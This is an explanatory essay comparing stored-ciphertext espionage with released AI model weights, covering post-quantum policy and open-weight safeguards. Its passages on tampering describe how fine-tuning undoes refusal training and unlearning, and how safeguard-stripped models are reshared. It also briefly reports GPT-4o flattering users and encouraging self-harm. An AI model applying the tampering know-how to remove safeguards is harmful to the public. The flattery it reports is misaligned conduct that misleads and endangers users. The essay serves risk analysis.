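# Store now, decrypt later, and released AI model weights kept for future attacks

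## Stored ciphertext and released model weights

Store now, decrypt later is a form of espionage in which an adversary records encrypted data today, keeps it, and reads it once someone works out how to break the encryption. Many writers call it "harvest now, decrypt later". Because of this threat, governments have started replacing the encryption on their networks before any quantum computer exists that can break it.

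Released AI model weights raise a concern similar to the one about stored ciphertext. Anyone can download the weights and keep them for years, so any protections the developer built into them have to hold against methods and computing power that did not exist at release. How well the comparison holds depends partly on what the adversary has stored in each case.

### What an eavesdropper keeps

Encryption turns a readable message into ciphertext, which looks random to anyone without the key. Two computers that already share a key can encrypt and decrypt data quickly with a symmetric cipher. Strangers on the internet share no key, so they first use public-key cryptography to agree on one in public. Usually, each side sends one number openly and keeps a related number private. Each then computes the same key from its own private number and the other side's public one. An eavesdropper can see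 both public numbers, but computing the key from them would require solving a mathematical problem (the discrete logarithm, or factoring in the older RSA system) that today's computers cannot finish in any useful time.

A large enough quantum computer could work out the secret key from the numbers exchanged openly during key agreement. Blanco-Romero, Almenares Mendoza and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks* that key agreement is the weak point because a quantum procedure called Shor's algorithm efficiently solves the public-key problems it relies on. Symmetric ciphers stay secure if their keys double in length. Anyone who recorded the whole conversation has the openly exchanged numbers as well as the ciphertext.

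The attacker records encrypted traffic, keeps it, and breaks the encryption later. Recording requires access to the traffic, for example by tapping a fibre-optic cable or getting an internet provider's cooperation, and a passive tap leaves no trace for the victim to find. Blanco-Romero and colleagues leave the cost of that access out of their model, though they call it a substantial obstacle. Keeping the recordings is easier. Ciphertext can't be compressed because it looks random, but Blanco-Romero and colleagues still find the cost of storing it trivial for a state.

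No quantum computer can yet work out the private keys, so the researchers simulated that step by patching standard software to record them. They then gave their own programs only those keys and the recorded traffic. Decryption was routine from there. The programs rebuilt the session keys and read the data in all four protocols tested, including those used for ordinary secure web browsing and remote logins.

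In NIST's *Quantum Computers May Put Internet Traffic at Risk*, an interview on the US standards agency's blog, the mathematician Andrew Regenscheid points out that health records or national security information may have to stay secret for decades, and that such data is exposed to the future risk from the moment someone sends it. New encryption protects only data sent after it is adopted, so the changeover is urgent. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, cites the risk of "adversaries collecting United States information now, and decrypting it later" and sets deadlines at the end of 2030 and 2031 for the most sensitive federal systems. Planners judge whether they have started early enough with a rule called Mosca's inequality, which adds the years the data must stay secret to the years the changeover will take and compares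 the total with the years until the current encryption can be broken.

### What a download hands over

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers, called weights. During training, a computer processes an enormous amount of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model predicts that text well. The model's knowledge is stored in the weights, but unlike a fact in a database, a fact in the weights has no address where someone could find and delete it.

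Many AI companies keep a model's weights on their own servers and let customers send questions to the model. In an open-weight release, the developer puts the weights online for anyone to download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, notes that most such releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline, so "open source" is usually the wrong name for them. An attacker needs neither to run or alter the model, although the largest models require a lot of hardware and people who know how to use it.

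A developer that releases a model's weights gives up the ability to replace every copy of a faulty version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own servers. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI has also published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when the paper was written. If testers had found the same fault in that model, OpenAI could have published corrected weights, but every old copy would have kept working.

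Once a model's weights are released, a fix reaches only the people who install it, and someone who wants to exploit the flaw won't. A company that hosts a model can watch for suspicious requests, close accounts, and filter out harmful questions or answers. It can't monitor a downloaded copy that runs on someone else's machine, perhaps offline. The user of that copy can also turn the filters off.

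NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, observed in 2024 that a distribution site such as Hugging Face can take weights down, but that people who already have them can keep sharing them. Taking a model down can still slow its spread, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (August 2025), which also suggests publishing a safer replacement so that the old model falls out of use sooner. Supporters and critics of open release agree that it can't be undone. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which calls safe open-weight models public goods, also calls release irreversible.

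### Is the knowledge still in the file?

Filters and account bans no longer apply once weights are released, so the only safeguards left are those the developer built into the weights. Developers mainly rely on refusal training, unlearning and data filtering. The main question about each is whether the hazardous knowledge is still in the file.

Refusal training changes how a model responds to harmful requests but leaves the underlying abilities in its weights. The developer further trains, or fine-tunes, an already trained model on examples of harmful requests in which the right response is to decline. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that survive underneath, and that a little more fine-tuning on a relevant task revives them.

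Unlearning is meant to remove hazardous knowledge from the model itself. One well-known method, circuit breaking, trains the model to keep its internal activity unchanged on harmless text and to shift it at right angles to its original direction on hazardous text, so that the model can no longer use what it learned. If this worked as intended, the knowledge would be gone, or effectively gone. Tse and colleagues summarise research that concludes that unlearning hides hazardous knowledge rather than removing it. Researchers have restored supposedly erased knowledge by fine-tuning a model on a few examples unrelated to the subject. Such examples could not have taught the model virology, for instance, so it must have retained that knowledge after unlearning.

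Data filtering acts before the model has learned anything. O'Brien and colleagues compiled a list of terms from papers on biology that could help with weapons, and checked every training document against it. The stricter version of their filter discarded every document with two or more of the terms, about 8% of the main body of documents. A gentler version, for the last stage of training, passed those documents to a small classifier that judged whether they were really about the dangerous topics. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The team then trained models from scratch on the filtered and the unfiltered text. The filtered models did much worse on questions about the hazardous biology but no worse on unrelated subjects, and they withstood more than ten times as much hostile fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training.

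A filtered model's weights don't contain the hazardous knowledge, at least so far as the filter caught it. The closest equivalent in cryptography is a message that was never sent, so filtering seems unlike the other safeguards when compared with stored ciphertext. For the same reason, it is probably the most promising safeguard for weights that will circulate for years. But a filtered model can still use hazardous material that someone gives it, by pasting in a scientific paper or connecting it to a search tool. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's researchers found one attempt at filtering ineffective when they applied it to gpt-oss. Nobody has shown how to filter out a harmful skill that is closely tied to a useful one. For example, attacking and defending a computer network require much the same knowledge.

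### Tampering and the life of a safeguard

Tampering means changing a model's weights or internal workings after release. The usual method is fine-tuning the model on examples the tamperer chooses. People can also edit or delete particular weights, merge two models into one, or steer the model's internal activity while it runs. A jailbreak, by contrast, is a prompt worded to get around the safeguards, and it works on hosted models too.

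Casper and colleagues assume that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make this laborious. Researchers therefore measure tamper resistance by how many training steps or dollars it takes to undo a safeguard using the attacks they tried. An attack that nobody tried may need far less. A safeguard thus has a lifetime, which runs from the model's release until a given class of attacker can afford to undo it.

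How long a safeguard lasts against one class of attacker can depend on what another class shares. Tse and colleagues distinguish four grades of attacker, from ordinary users with off-the-shelf tools to organisations with resources like the developer's own, and observe that attackers in one grade can help those in another. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and upload the result, which an ordinary user then only has to download. So the safeguard lasts no longer against hobbyists than against the first capable team willing to share. According to Casper and colleagues, thousands of open-weight text models are versions that somebody has fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Most modern encrypted traffic, by contrast, has to be broken one recorded session at a time, even with a quantum computer, because secure connections now usually begin with a fresh key agreement.

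### The comparison

Put side by side, the two cases match up like this.

| | Store now, decrypt later | Released weights |
|---|---|---|
| What the adversary keeps | Recorded ciphertext | A downloaded copy of the weights |
| What the protection holds back | The secret | The suppressed capability |
| When the protection ends | The day the encryption breaks | The day the safeguard fails |
| What the defender can still do | Change the encryption on later traffic | Put better safeguards on later releases |

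The analogy between stored ciphertext and released weights is strongest on later defences, which protect only what has not yet been sent or released. Before sending or releasing anything, a sender or developer therefore has to consider attacks that may be years away. The analogy is weaker on whether the file contains something hidden for an attacker to uncover. It does after refusal training or unlearning, but the comparison fits training-data filtering poorly.

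The table also leaves out two differences. One is that an open-weight model is useful from the day of its release, so people keep copies for ordinary reasons. Ciphertext is useless to a spy until somebody breaks it, so the attack depends on storing it until then. If someone removes a model's safeguards in the first week, storage has played no part in the resulting harm.

Released model weights also differ from stored ciphertext because the capability they provide is not unique. A foreign service that decrypts a diplomatic cable fifteen years from now may learn something it could not have learned any other way. Someone who removes an old model's safeguards may find that a newer model, or some other source, already offers much the same help. The harm that a release adds beyond what such substitutes already make possible is its marginal risk. Tse and colleagues consider that risk minimal where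 an open model only repeats what is cheap and accessible elsewhere. The complete failure of a safeguard could therefore do little damage if it happened late enough.

An attacker seems to have little reason to wait when refusal training is a model's only protection. The UK AI Security Institute wrote in 2025 that a few dozen training examples and a matter of minutes were enough to undo the fine-tuning safeguards of the time. An attacker has more reason to wait if the model's training data was filtered to leave out a subject. Computing might get cheaper, a collection of text that teaches the missing subject might turn up, or someone might invent a better way to tamper with the model.

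Later methods can make an old model more capable than it was at release, which could give attackers another reason to wait, one with no parallel in cryptography. Casper and colleagues cite work in which a small amount of fine-tuning and longer step-by-step reasoning took models well past their advertised abilities, and they say that researchers understand such "capability overhangs" poorly in open-weight models. Someone who has kept old weights might be waiting more for such an improvement than for a safeguard to fail. By the time the improvement comes, though, they may be able to download a newer model that is more capable than the improved old one.

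## How post-quantum policy plans for stored ciphertext

Governments have to set deadlines for replacing today's public-key encryption, although nobody knows when a quantum computer will break it. Their planning starts from Mosca's inequality, named after the cryptographer Michele Mosca.

### Mosca's inequality

Count everything in years from today. Let *x* be how long the data must stay secret, *y* how long the organisation will take to change its encryption, and *z* how long it will be until someone can break the encryption now in use. During the changeover the organisation keeps sending data under the old encryption. The last vulnerable message therefore goes out *y* years from now and has to stay secret until year *x* + *y*. An eavesdropper who recorded that message can read it in year *z*, which is too early if

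*x* + *y* > *z*.

Suppose a company's financial records must stay confidential for 7 years, its switch to post-quantum encryption will take 10, and its current encryption will be broken in 15. Since 7 + 10 is more than 15, the company is moving too slowly. Records sent in the first eight years will no longer be sensitive by year 15, but those sent in the last two years of the switch still will be. If the company finished in eight years, none of its stored ciphertext would still be sensitive when the encryption was broken.

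A faster changeover doesn't always protect the data. *Harvest Now Decrypt Later* (Mascelli and Rodden, 2025), a Federal Reserve staff paper, gives an example in which the data must stay secret for 10 years, the changeover takes 2 and the encryption is broken after 5. Someone who copies the data in 2025 can read it in 2030, five years before the need for secrecy ends. Because the secrecy period *x* is already longer than the time to the break *z*, even an overnight changeover would leave the copied data at risk, and would only limit how much more the eavesdropper collects.

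State secrets and medical records are mostly in that position. Blanco-Romero and colleagues give secrecy periods of more than 25 years for classified communications and 25 to 50 years for health records. They cite surveys in which experts expect a quantum computer capable of breaking current encryption between 2030 and 2040. But their claim that capture today guarantees later compromise whenever the inequality holds is too strong, because the inequality holds for the company above and nothing that company sends today is at risk.

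The least certain number is *z*. Mascelli and Rodden cite a survey in which one in three experts expected the break before 2032, but they suspect that trying to fix a date is a distraction. They propose that organisations rank their systems by how easily a quantum computer could break them, and replace the weakest encryption first. The date hardly matters for a 50-year secret, since every year in the surveys' range gives the same answer, but it matters a great deal for a 7-year secret. The same sum works in principle for a model's safeguards, though *z* is even harder to estimate there.

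### What a changeover leaves exposed

Post-quantum cryptography is designed to withstand attacks by both quantum and ordinary computers. An organisation that adopts it can re-encrypt the files on its own disks, but not the copy in someone else's archive. The sender can sometimes make that copy worthless, for instance by changing a password it contains, but a genome or a diagnosis can't be replaced in this way.

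How much stored traffic an attacker can decrypt with one broken key depends on how the connections were set up. In an older mode of web encryption, the browser encrypts its secret with the server's long-term RSA key. When Blanco-Romero and colleagues tested that mode, a single recovered key could decrypt every session that had used it. Newer protocols prevent this by agreeing on a fresh key for each connection. Some shortcuts for resuming an earlier connection weaken this protection, because an attacker who breaks the original session can also read data sent at the start of the resumed ones.

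SSH, the usual protocol for remote logins, can agree on new keys partway through a connection, which makes a recorded connection harder to decrypt. With the most aggressive setting tested, reading all of a 5-megabyte transfer would take 37 separate quantum computations, while the recording grew by only 2.1%. The protocol that currently encrypts web traffic has no equivalent in use.

A partial move to post-quantum encryption also helps eavesdroppers choose which traffic to store. The two ends of a connection negotiate their key agreement method in the open, so an eavesdropper can discard the quantum-resistant sessions and keep the rest. By late 2025, more than half of the human-generated traffic on the network of Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, used post-quantum key agreement. Organisations that move late will make up a growing share of the traffic worth recording.

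Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a piece of software, are less urgent to replace than encryption. A forger needs the quantum computer at the time of the forgery, and by then recipients may have stopped accepting the old signatures. Switching to new encryption does not protect ciphertext that an attacker has already stored.

### The deadlines

Executive Order 14412, issued on 22 June 2026, likewise puts secrecy first. It directs the government's budget office to require agencies to move their most important systems to post-quantum key establishment by 31 December 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by 31 December 2031. According to the order, the later decryption would come "once large-scale quantum computers are operational".

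Federal agencies had previously been working towards 2035. The order's new dates apply to "high value assets" and to systems where a security failure would have a high impact. They exclude National Security Systems, which include classified networks, and the order sets no new completion date for ordinary federal systems. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) therefore overstates the order's scope in describing it as moving the mandatory federal deadline from 2035 to 2030. The order also calls for a proposed rule that would require covered contractors to comply with the new standards by the end of 2030.

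By Mosca's reckoning, even 2030 is late for a secret that has to last 25 years. A file sent under the old encryption in December 2030 would need to stay unreadable until 2055. The deadline limits how much such material accumulates, but the order cannot protect what agencies have already sent.

National Security Systems have a separate timetable, set out on 1 October by the NSA (2026), the US agency responsible for signals intelligence and for protecting these networks. From 2027, all new commercial equipment for these systems must be able to support quantum-resistant methods. By 2030, agencies are to phase out older equipment that can't.

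On 2 December the NSA (2026) told the systems' owners and suppliers to speed up immediately. It asked them to list every place they use public-key cryptography and to give priority to the signatures that devices check before running their built-in software. Those checks may be impossible to update after purchase, so a device bought with the wrong ones may need replacing. The agency also gave a new reason to hurry, saying that AI companies had told the government about discoveries that affected some cryptography already in use.

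British officials gave most users calmer advice. Otto quotes Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, as urging organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to move faster and asking for "a measured approach" from others.

### What it costs to keep the traffic

Blanco-Romero and colleagues based their estimate on what an eavesdropper must store to read a single connection later. The recording has to include the opening exchange, in which the two ends agree on a key, the encrypted data, and a small amount of packaging around each chunk of that data. The opening exchange takes about 2 kilobytes for the current web protocol and at least 5 for a remote login. The eavesdropper has to keep all of it, because both ends mix a fingerprint of it into their keys, and a missing byte would produce the wrong keys. For a message of about a kilobyte, the opening exchange and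 packaging make the recording several times larger than the message. For messages above 100 kilobytes, they add only 3 to 7%, so the total cost depends almost entirely on the volume of traffic.

The world's broadband users moved about 8.8 zettabytes, or 8.8 billion terabytes, in 2025. At a commercial cloud price of $12.16 per terabyte per year, storing one per cent of that would cost about $1.1 billion a year, and storing all of it would cost $107 billion a year.

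Those figures cover storing one year's recordings for one year, but a real archive would have to keep growing. If an eavesdropper adds the same 1% every year for ten years, it pays for the first year's recordings ten times, the second year's nine times and so on, for a total of 55 annual bills, or about $59 billion. The team's own ten-year projection, which allows for changes in traffic and prices, is on the order of $10 billion to $100 billion. The team calls the storage cost "trivial", which is hard to justify at those prices, even for a large state. The description is more reasonable for magnetic tape, which has a one-time cost of $5.25 per terabyte and can last more than 50 years. Tape for the same ten years of recordings would cost about $4.6 billion, excluding buildings and machinery.

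A sensible eavesdropper would choose traffic by website rather than record a random 1%. The name of the website someone is visiting usually travels unencrypted, so it is easy to keep a health ministry's traffic and ignore the rest. Encrypted Client Hello, a newer feature, hides the name, but it helps little if no other website shares the site's IP address.

The model leaves out the cost of tapping the traffic and also the resources needed for decryption, which may be the tighter limit. In one illustration, the team supposes that a future quantum computer needs an hour per key, which it considers an aggressive assumption. Running nonstop, that machine would decrypt fewer than 9,000 sessions a year, while the world produces around ten trillion a day. An eavesdropper could therefore store vastly more than it could read, and most people's recorded traffic would probably stay unread because the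 machine's time would go to more valuable targets, such as embassies.

### Is anyone doing it?

In June 2026 the White House order described collection for later decryption as a risk. In October the NSA said adversaries were already doing it, and it repeated this in December. Neither NSA statement names a country, a target or a stolen archive.

An intelligence agency may well have evidence that it can't publish. It also has a stake in the argument, because it wants the operators of these networks to move faster. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, notes that much of the cryptography community regards the NSA as a malicious actor, though he also calls it the most useful source of technical information about the December discoveries. Its warnings are good evidence of what the agency believes, but outsiders can't check them.

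Large-scale interception is much better documented. Blanco-Romero and colleagues cite official US reviews from 2013 and 2023 and an analysis of Edward Snowden's disclosures as evidence of state programmes that record internet traffic in bulk. They also cite a Russian law that makes internet providers pay for collection. This evidence establishes that some states have the access and the storage, but not that any of them keeps encrypted traffic to decrypt with a future quantum computer.

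The best precedent for storing ciphertext and decrypting it later is Venona, an American project to read Soviet telegrams from the 1940s. The Soviet services used one-time pads, which are unbreakable if the sender uses each page of random key only once. During the war the Soviet manufacturer printed some pages twice. US Army codebreakers began studying the stored telegrams in 1943, found the duplication, and in late 1946 began to read messages that Soviet intelligence had sent years before. The project continued until 1980 and recovered all or part of about 3,000 messages, which helped identify the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs and others.

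Venona shows that a state will keep ciphertext for decades without knowing whether it will ever be able to decrypt it, and that old messages can still be worth reading. It's a weaker precedent for the quantum case, because the messages would have been safe if Soviet officials had followed their own rules. Someone using today's public-key encryption can do everything correctly and still be exposed.

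No public case has emerged of anyone keeping modern ciphertext specifically to decrypt it with a quantum computer. This is weak evidence that nobody is doing so, because a passive tap leaves no trace, and since nobody can read such an archive yet, no leaked document or arrested spy could reveal it. Some states are probably doing this, given what they can already intercept and what Venona yielded, though how much they keep, and whose, is a guess.

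### A record that everyone holds

An attacker can harvest a public ledger without tapping any communications. In a distributed ledger, or blockchain, many computers keep identical copies of a record of transactions. Anyone can run a full node on the Bitcoin network, which means downloading the entire record since 2009 and keeping it up to date. Mascelli and Rodden use Bitcoin to examine what happens when the material an attacker wants is already on thousands of machines.

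They find that the network could do a lot to prevent theft. A quantum computer could work out the private key that controls someone's coins, but the owner can move the coins to an address with post-quantum protection first. The network could also adopt a new version of the ledger that accepts only post-quantum methods. Such changes are hard to impose on a community with no central authority, and some owners will never act, but the changes would protect those who made them.

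Moving coins to a new address does not, however, protect the privacy of transactions recorded under the old one, and a new version of the ledger doesn't alter copies that people have already downloaded. Mascelli and Rodden conclude that even if the whole community adopted every measure they consider, the old records would remain vulnerable. Users' privacy is then protected only if the information stops mattering before anyone can reveal it.

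Bitcoin fits this argument poorly. Its transactions are public from the start, and its ledger consists largely of signatures and hashes (short fingerprints of data), which don't hide a message that someone could later decrypt. Mascelli and Rodden accept that visible data has no privacy to lose, and they are somewhat vague about what a quantum computer would newly reveal. They suggest it would allow closer analysis of old, dormant addresses and expose private material in contracts. Their case is stronger for ledgers that encrypt amounts or the parties' names.

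Even so, a public ledger is the closest parallel in cryptography to an open-weight release. Many people hold the same file for ordinary reasons, and someone waiting for a way to attack it looks no different from the rest. The ledger fits on ordinary disks, as most models' weights do. Upgrading the ledger, like releasing a corrected version of a model, changes only what people use from then on. The eavesdropper in the usual account of stored ciphertext has to gain access to a cable and guess which traffic will matter, but someone attacking a ledger or a model doesn't have to do either.

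### When the break comes from mathematics

Forecasts of *z* mostly track hardware, such as how many reliable quantum bits a machine has. But someone could also find a better attack for ordinary or quantum computers, and research papers give less warning of that than hardware progress does. AI systems made this possibility much harder to ignore in late 2026.

On 30 November Anthropic published a new quantum attack on certain lattice problems, found with its AI. A lattice is a regular grid of points, which in cryptography extends to hundreds of dimensions. In one of the hard problems that cryptographers build on lattices, the attacker must solve a set of linear equations, but each answer contains a small random error that makes the usual methods fail. The US standards agency NIST based two of its main post-quantum standards on problems of this kind, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for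 signatures. Both use lattices with extra algebraic structure, which makes them more efficient. According to Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, the new attack exploits this structure, which the most practical earlier attacks essentially ignored.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group, or CIRG, a panel of cryptographers, had some members who saw the results two weeks before publication. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the attack's running time, when the number of structured components is fixed, as

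*n*^O(log *n*),

where *n* is the size of each component. This is the same as 2 raised to a power that grows with the square of log *n*. If *n* rises from 256 to 1,024, the square of its base-2 logarithm goes from 64 to 100. Under an attack whose exponent grew in proportion to *n*, that exponent would quadruple. Making the components larger therefore buys much less security against a quantum computer than cryptographers had believed.

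The formula leaves out enormous constants, however. CIRG estimates that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Older attacks, already far out of practical reach, would need far less computation. The two standards also gain strength by adding components while *n* stays at 256, so the improvement doesn't apply directly to how they scale. Anthropic found no better attack that runs on ordinary computers against any mainstream lattice system. Other results in the same collection strengthen the theoretical case for lattices without the extra structure.

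CIRG expects the attack to improve soon but doesn't know whether the improvements will extend to the real standards. It still recommends continuing the changeover, since a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources. Ryan advises organisations already using the new standards to do nothing for now, because a rushed replacement could introduce mistakes that expose more data than the attack does. On 3 December, NIST (2026) responded to the recent research with a statement that, as Soghoian points out, names no algorithms and gives no technical details.

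The weaknesses behind the NSA's December warning are a separate matter, though the two stories broke in the same week. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses "have always existed" in the underlying mathematics, don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. They haven't said which systems are involved. Earlier in the year, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. The attacks didn't affect systems in use.

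These discoveries mean that planners should read *z* in Mosca's inequality as the time until the first successful attack of any kind, which a forecast based only on quantum hardware may overestimate. The June order tied later decryption to large quantum computers, but the NSA's December statement says that adversaries are collecting data to decrypt "once the capabilities become available", wording that also covers mathematical attacks. Whoever finds a mathematical attack can also keep it secret, so defenders might continue planning as if *z* had not yet passed.

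The replacement encryption has its own *z*, because an eavesdropper can record traffic protected by ML-KEM today and wait for a better lattice attack, just as it waits for a quantum computer to open older traffic. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) was surprised by the NSA's urgency because the post-quantum algorithms are relatively new, which is a fair objection to relying on them alone. Many browsers and large networks already combine ML-KEM with an older key agreement, so an eavesdropper has to break both to read the session. CIRG encourages combining methods with different mathematical foundations. It also wants NIST to standardise more alternatives, even less efficient ones, and wants systems designed so that operators can quickly replace a failed method, although replacing it wouldn't protect traffic that had already been recorded. Anthropic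 and OpenAI have moved the changeover of their own systems forward by several years, to the first half of 2027.

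## Who keeps copies of released weights, and why

Companies, researchers and hobbyists around the world keep copies of released weights, nearly always because they want to use the model. There seems to be no publicly documented case of anyone storing weights to defeat the safeguards years later. But the existing copies already form an archive that a future attacker can copy from, whatever their holders intend. With ciphertext, the same lack of documented cases leaves it uncertain whether an archive exists at all.

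### From the hosting site to private disks

Most open-weight models circulate through Hugging Face. The site hosted more than 3 million public models in late 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026), a Chinese summary of the site's autumn report. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* attributes nearly half of all downloads to about 200 models.

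Copies of a popular model spread quickly. Z.AI published GLM-5.3 on 4 September 2026, and within weeks Interconnects' index of open models, *Artifacts Hub*, showed 410,100 downloads. GLM-5.3-Flash, released nine days earlier, had 761,400.

Download counts are a poor guide to how many copies survive, because a server that fetches the weights each time it starts is counted each time. The listing for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5*, a Chinese model with 1.1 trillion weights, showed 5.35 million downloads in spring 2026. If its file uses as much storage per weight as that of the company's next large model, 5.35 million full copies would fill more than 3 million terabytes, so most of those downloads were probably repeats or partial fetches. Totals across models are also hard to interpret. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging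 Face's records up to August 2025. Fifteen months later, the People's Daily (人民日报) article *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026) gave an industry ministry figure of more than 10 billion for Chinese models alone. The ministry may be including other sites or counting differently.

Download counts can also understate how many people use a model, because one downloaded copy can serve a very large number of them. Interconnects recorded only 6,400 downloads of Tencent's Hy4 preview while customers were putting 1.9 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day through the model on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to companies running models.

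Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released on 27 July 2026, is an example of where copies of released weights go. Hugging Face lists the complete model as 118 files totalling 1.56 terabytes, last updated on the day of release. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, noted that OpenRouter was already offering the model from seven providers that day. Companies that want to run it themselves can get it through Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page for Dell servers.

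Moonshot AI's successor model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, followed in November. Its page has a button that copies the model to the user's own cloud storage, and lists the commands for running it on a local machine. The chip company NVIDIA runs a copy that handled 17 million requests in 30 days (NVIDIA, 2026). Software for loading models usually leaves the weights in a cache folder after the first run, so many people have a copy without having decided to keep one.

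People who use modified versions of a model may also need to keep the original. Developers have built more than 170,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen series, according to 凤凰网. Some contain a full set of altered weights, but others are small files of adjustments that work only with the original.

A copy of released weights from a stranger can be as good as one from the developer. Hugging Face displays a hash for each large file, and anyone who recorded the hashes of the official release can check that a later copy matches it exactly.

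People sometimes delete their copies. The Hugging Face user John1604, who was close to the limit on free public storage, announced the deletion of a compressed version of Kimi K2 Thinking that took up nearly a terabyte and had too few downloads. An obscure model could disappear if everyone who held a copy did the same. But the capable, popular models that an attacker would most likely want also have the most copies.

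### What a copy costs to keep

Storing the 1.56 terabytes of Kimi K3 costs about $19 a year at the cloud price that Blanco-Romero and colleagues used for recorded traffic. At the same price, storing one per cent of a year's broadband traffic costs $1.1 billion a year. Storing the model on magnetic tape would have a one-time cost of about $8.

The size of the file depends on how precisely it records each weight. According to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), the 2.8 trillion weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro would take about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each and about 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits. Storing even the larger version would cost $68 a year. Keeping all 200 of the models that dominate Hugging Face's downloads would cost less than $4,000 a year, even if every one were as large as Kimi K3, which few are.

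The gap is so wide because an eavesdropper doesn't know which conversations will matter and has to record many of them, whereas everyone who downloads a model gets the same file. A single surviving copy can supply every later attacker.

A person can store the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro for years without owning hardware that could run the model, and rent or buy that hardware later. 问舟 points out that a single machine with consumer graphics cards has practically no chance of running it.

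### Leaks and withdrawals

A publisher can do little to stop model weights from spreading once others have copies. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted them on the forum 4chan as a torrent, which lets users download pieces of a file from one another's computers, so there was no central server to shut down. Meta sent takedown notices to websites, but the weights kept circulating.

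In April 2024 a Microsoft research team published WizardLM-2 and withdrew it almost immediately, saying it had missed a toxicity test that the company required before release. People who already had the weights reposted them. Running the test later could still inform a corrected version, but it could not change the copies already in circulation.

The company Runway published the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 2022 and removed it from Hugging Face in August 2024. Programs that fetched the model from Runway's page stopped working until their users pointed them to another copy. Volunteers were soon maintaining a mirror on the same site under a different account.

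All three models were popular, so they are a biased sample. A developer might successfully withdraw a model that hardly anyone wanted, and nobody would write about it. Still, *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) states that released models "cannot be recalled", and these cases support that, at least for the models that matter most here.

These copies would exist even if no attacker had planned ahead. People spread LLaMA because they wanted to use it straight away. It had no refusal training to defeat, since Meta had released it as a plain text predictor.

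### What takedowns and export controls can reach

A government has far more power over a model that its developer hosts than over one whose weights have been released. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide. According to the Atlantic Council, it restored access on 1 July, after the department lifted the restrictions.

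No order could have done the same to Kimi K3. Khawam argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can still work "but only at the right chokepoints". The most obvious chokepoint is before publication, when only one company has the file. Afterwards, a government can pressure distribution sites and companies that run the model for customers, and it can restrict the hardware that the largest models need. But it has no practical way to find and erase a file on a private disk, let alone one in another country.

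Uren (2026) reported in July, in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, that the Trump administration seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology, and that China was apparently considering export restrictions that would cover open weights. Beijing would have something to lose by restricting them. Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that China gives weights away to sell the technology around them and make other countries dependent on it. Controls by either government could slow the next release or make it harder to find, but they would not affect copies that people have already downloaded.

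An article in Just Security argues that export controls on open models are likely to be "porous and ineffective", and that policymakers should instead decide how each model is released based on its risks. It notes that the Biden administration's export rule for model weights covered only closed models. The objection is right about copies that people already hold, but it is less convincing for very large models, because most of their users depend on a company with suitable servers. If the hosting companies dropped Kimi K3.1 Pro, most of its casual users would lose access, but a state agency or a well-funded criminal group with its own servers would hardly be affected.

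Licences have much the same limits. Willison explains that the Kimi K3 licence requires a company that sells access to models to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot AI once its group's revenue passes $20 million over 12 months. A large cloud provider will take that requirement seriously, but it won't deter someone planning a cyberattack.

In the United States, controls on publication might also face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech and recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections either way.

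### Why people keep them

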